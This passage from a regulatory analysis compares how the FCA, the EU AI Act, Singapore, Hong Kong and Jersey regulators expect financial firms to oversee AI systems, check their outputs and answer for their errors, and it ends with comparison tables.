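The FCA is also preparing for systems that act for customers. The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA, studied the long-term effects of AI on retail finance and described a spectrum of autonomy with five roles. The more a system does by itself, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes. A tool that compares mortgages leaves the customer to read the terms and apply, but an agent that also applies may commit the customer to a mortgage with a large exit charge before the customer has seen the terms.

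According to LawFuel, the FCA is building the review's recommendations into its current work. In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms and also for technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy financial agents. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently with customers. This transparency helps customers object only if it comes before the agent acts.

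Firms have good reason to study the October examples. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expect more supervision and enforcement. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and to have evidence ready. The FCA can fine a firm for breaking the rule behind an example of poor practice, though not for resembling the example itself.

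### European Union: oversight written into law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most detailed legal duty of human oversight among the rules covered here. It applies to "high-risk" systems and divides the work between two parties. The provider, which develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, such as a bank that uses it, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The people overseeing it must be able to:

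- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is not working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The Act does not require a person to approve every credit decision. A bank could let a high-risk scoring system run by itself if someone monitored it and could intervene in practice. The Act's strictest rule, that two people must separately confirm a result, applies to certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

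The drafters were right to mention automation bias by name, which few laws do. But the experiments with forewarned programmers and AI-trained physicians suggest that awareness is a weak requirement. A bank could train its officers, document that they know about automation bias, and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

The Act addresses wrong outputs mainly through requirements on the system itself. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare it in the instructions for use. If a provider declares that its system classifies 95% of borrowers correctly, the bank can expect about 50 errors in 1,000 applications and plan its reviews accordingly. Accuracy may differ for the bank's own customers, so the bank should measure it again.

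### Which financial uses are high-risk

The Act lists two financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list.

The packaging company's €12 million loan is therefore not high-risk under the Act, while a €500 consumer loan is. If the company's owner personally guarantees the loan and the system also scores the owner, that part of the assessment is high-risk. The Act is meant to protect safety and fundamental rights, so its list of high-risk uses is a poor guide to where a bank could lose the most money.

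The EU AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. A program that sorts application documents by type might qualify. A system that profiles people, as credit scoring normally does, can't use the exemption. So a bank can't take a credit-scoring system off the list by having an officer review its scores.

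Firms that breach the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. People affected by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it, which would be hard for an officer who approved a refusal without understanding it.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and insurance, partly because the technical standards firms need in order to comply were late.

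The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits when lenders can make decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be a restricted automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't escape the restriction just by having an employee sign whatever the score implies, and no other rule discussed here comes as close to making such rubber-stamping a legal problem.

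### Singapore and Hong Kong

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. The draft guidelines apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Uses rated as higher risk would need stronger controls, including human oversight. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI risks.

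Guidelines in Singapore are not law, and a firm can't be fined simply for departing from them. But the Monetary Authority of Singapore can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses how risky the firm is. That gives them more force than the American guidance, because US regulators promised not to criticise banks for ignoring it.

The draft leaves the form of oversight largely to the firm. Reliance is a useful factor to rate because it can rise without any change to the model. Suppose ten analysts at a bank use a tool to prepare memos they could write themselves. After three years, seven have left and the bank hasn't replaced them. The tool's error rate may be the same, but the bank now has fewer people who can spot an error or take over if the tool fails.

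Hong Kong's regulators are more specific. In August 2024 the HKMA told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deploying customer-facing generative AI, with people retaining control of decisions so that outputs are accurate and not misleading. Banks should also let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person where practicable. Because the HKMA specified the early stage, the guidance implies that banks can relax human control later, though a sensible bank would measure the error rate first.

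In November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates Hong Kong's securities firms, issued a circular on language models. The SFC treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, it expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, because the models can hallucinate. It also expects firms to test whether rewording a prompt changes the answer, and to tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

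Of the documents discussed here, the SFC's circular comes closest to a general rule that a person must check each output. Such a check suits an analyst's report better than a chatbot that gives thousands of answers a day, though a firm could restrict the chatbot to factual questions and pass requests for advice to an adviser. The check covers only factual accuracy, so a recommendation with correct figures would pass even if the investment were unsuitable for the client.

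### Jersey's practical examples

Jersey, a small financial centre in the Channel Islands, has some of the clearest guidance on checking AI outputs. The island's financial regulator, the JFSC, issued its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* in July 2026. The guidance creates no new requirements. Firms remain accountable for the results when they use AI, as with any other technology.

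The JFSC defines hallucination as fabricated or unsupported output, which is often fluent and confident. This definition would cover both the invented supply contract and the wrong debt figure. It defines human oversight as review, challenge, approval or intervention by a competent person. Oversight can range from periodic checks of low-risk outputs to mandatory approval before anyone acts.

In its most useful example for a bank, a firm preparing a regulatory report uses generative AI to organise and draft the narrative, but takes the figures and factual statements from approved internal data. Staff check the text against that data, are trained to spot fabricated content, and record the reviewer's sign-off. Review is easier because the model is not supposed to supply facts, so any figure that is not in the source data must be wrong. A program could check for such figures automatically.

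In another example, an AI tool checks new customers' applications for missing documents and signs of money laundering. The firm tests the tool on cases with known warning signs, sends higher-risk cases to a skilled person and records when people override the tool. In a separate example, the tool stops working, but the firm keeps accepting customers and misses the warning signs. A person assigned to review the tool's alerts might not notice the failure, because there would also be no alerts if all the customers were honest. The firm needs an automatic warning when the tool goes down, and a rule to pause applications or check them by hand.

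The guidance also describes a fraud detection model that gets worse as criminals change their methods. The JFSC suggests tracking both false alarms and missed frauds. To count missed frauds, the firm has to sample transactions the model passed, as with suspicious-activity reports.

An appendix sorts AI uses into three levels. The last column applies them to a bank.

| Level | When it is likely to apply | Suggested response | Illustrative use |
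|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An error is unlikely to have material consequences | Record the use, assign an owner, test it and review it periodically | Summaries of internal meetings |
| Medium | AI informs decisions, but material outcomes get meaningful human review | Formal approval, structured testing and defined human oversight | Credit memos that an officer checks |
| Higher | AI could materially affect customers, core operations or regulatory reporting | Senior approval, independent validation or challenge, and a fallback or manual override | A system that decides loans itself |

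Under the middle row, a bank can place its memo tool at the medium level because an officer reviews each memo, and that lower level brings lighter controls. If the officer catches only 40% of serious errors, the review may not be "meaningful", but the classification process would not reveal this weakness. The JFSC tells firms to consider the strength of human checks when they assess materiality, but does not suggest how to measure that strength. The OCC's framework has the same problem, because it also lets banks count human oversight when they classify a use. A bank should test its reviewers before it relies on them to justify a lower level.

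### Where the rules conflict

The authorities differ on which tools their rules cover. In the US, the April guidance covers a conventional model that predicts loan defaults but not a language model that drafts a memo. The JFSC's guidance, by contrast, covers generative AI but excludes established statistical models that other rules already govern, such as those banks use to estimate credit losses in their accounts. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines "model" to include qualitative outputs, so the definition can cover a written memo. A bank with one global list of models would have to include the same tool for some countries and exclude it for others.

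Regulators also disagree about whether a human reviewer makes a use less risky. In Jersey and under the OCC's framework, strong human checks can lower a use's risk classification. Under the AI Act, credit scoring of people is high-risk however good the reviewer is. A bank that adds a second officer to its consumer lending might therefore justify lighter controls on the system in the US, but it would have the same duties in the EU. The European approach is harder to game, since a bank gains nothing from exaggerating how well its officers check, but the American approach gives banks a reason to improve their reviews, provided that examiners ask for proof.

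Regulators differ most in practice over whether a person should approve each output. The SFC expects this for investment advice from a language model. The OCC lets a bank consider the number of outputs, which could lead the bank to choose monitoring instead, and some British regulators doubt that individual approval is a sound control at all. A firm that wants to offer the same automated investment adviser in London and Hong Kong would need a person to approve its advice before clients in Hong Kong receive it, or would have to leave out the advice there. A firm can comply everywhere by following the strictest rules, but it then pays for individual approval even where monitoring might work better.

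Hong Kong's expectations have applied since 2024, while most of the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027. American regulators had planned to ask for comments on generative AI before deciding what else to do. A bank that designs its controls around today's American position may have to rebuild them for Europe within a year.

The authorities' requirements for evidence overlap more than their other requirements. Version records, logs of prompts and outputs, test results after each update, and records of overrides would be useful to every authority in the table. Most of the documents call for evidence that a review took place or that the reviewer was qualified. None of them requires a bank to record how many planted errors its officers catch.

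| Authority | Does it bind? | When must a person approve? | Who answers for errors? | What evidence of effective review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | No, and it excludes generative AI | No rule | The bank | None for generative AI; independent expert challenge for other models |
| OCC examiner framework | No, but examiners may use it | No fixed rule; depends on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume | The bank, with accountable executives | Testing, monitoring, documentation and audit |
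| FINRA | The report doesn't, but the rules behind it do | No fixed rule; firms consider where agents need approval | The broker and its supervisors | Logs, model versions and regular checks of outputs |
| UK FCA | The examples don't, but the rules behind them do | No general rule for AI | The firm, and senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps | Evidence of good customer outcomes and of reasonable steps |
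| EU AI Act | Yes, for listed uses from December 2027 | Not for each credit or insurance decision | The provider and the deployer, each for its own duties | Competent, trained overseers who can override the system; declared accuracy |
| Singapore (2025 draft) | Not law, but can affect the supervisor's assessment | The firm decides according to risk | The firm, with board and senior management oversight | AI inventory, risk ratings, testing and monitoring |
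| Hong Kong HKMA | Supervisory expectation | Early stage of customer-facing generative AI | The bank, its board and senior management | Human control that keeps outputs accurate and not misleading |
| Hong Kong SFC | Supervisory expectation | Before investment advice, recommendations or research reach a client | The firm and its senior management | Review for factual accuracy, and documented validation |
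| Jersey JFSC | No new requirements; existing duties bind | Can be mandatory in higher-risk cases | The firm | Checks against source data, reviewer sign-off and records of overrides |
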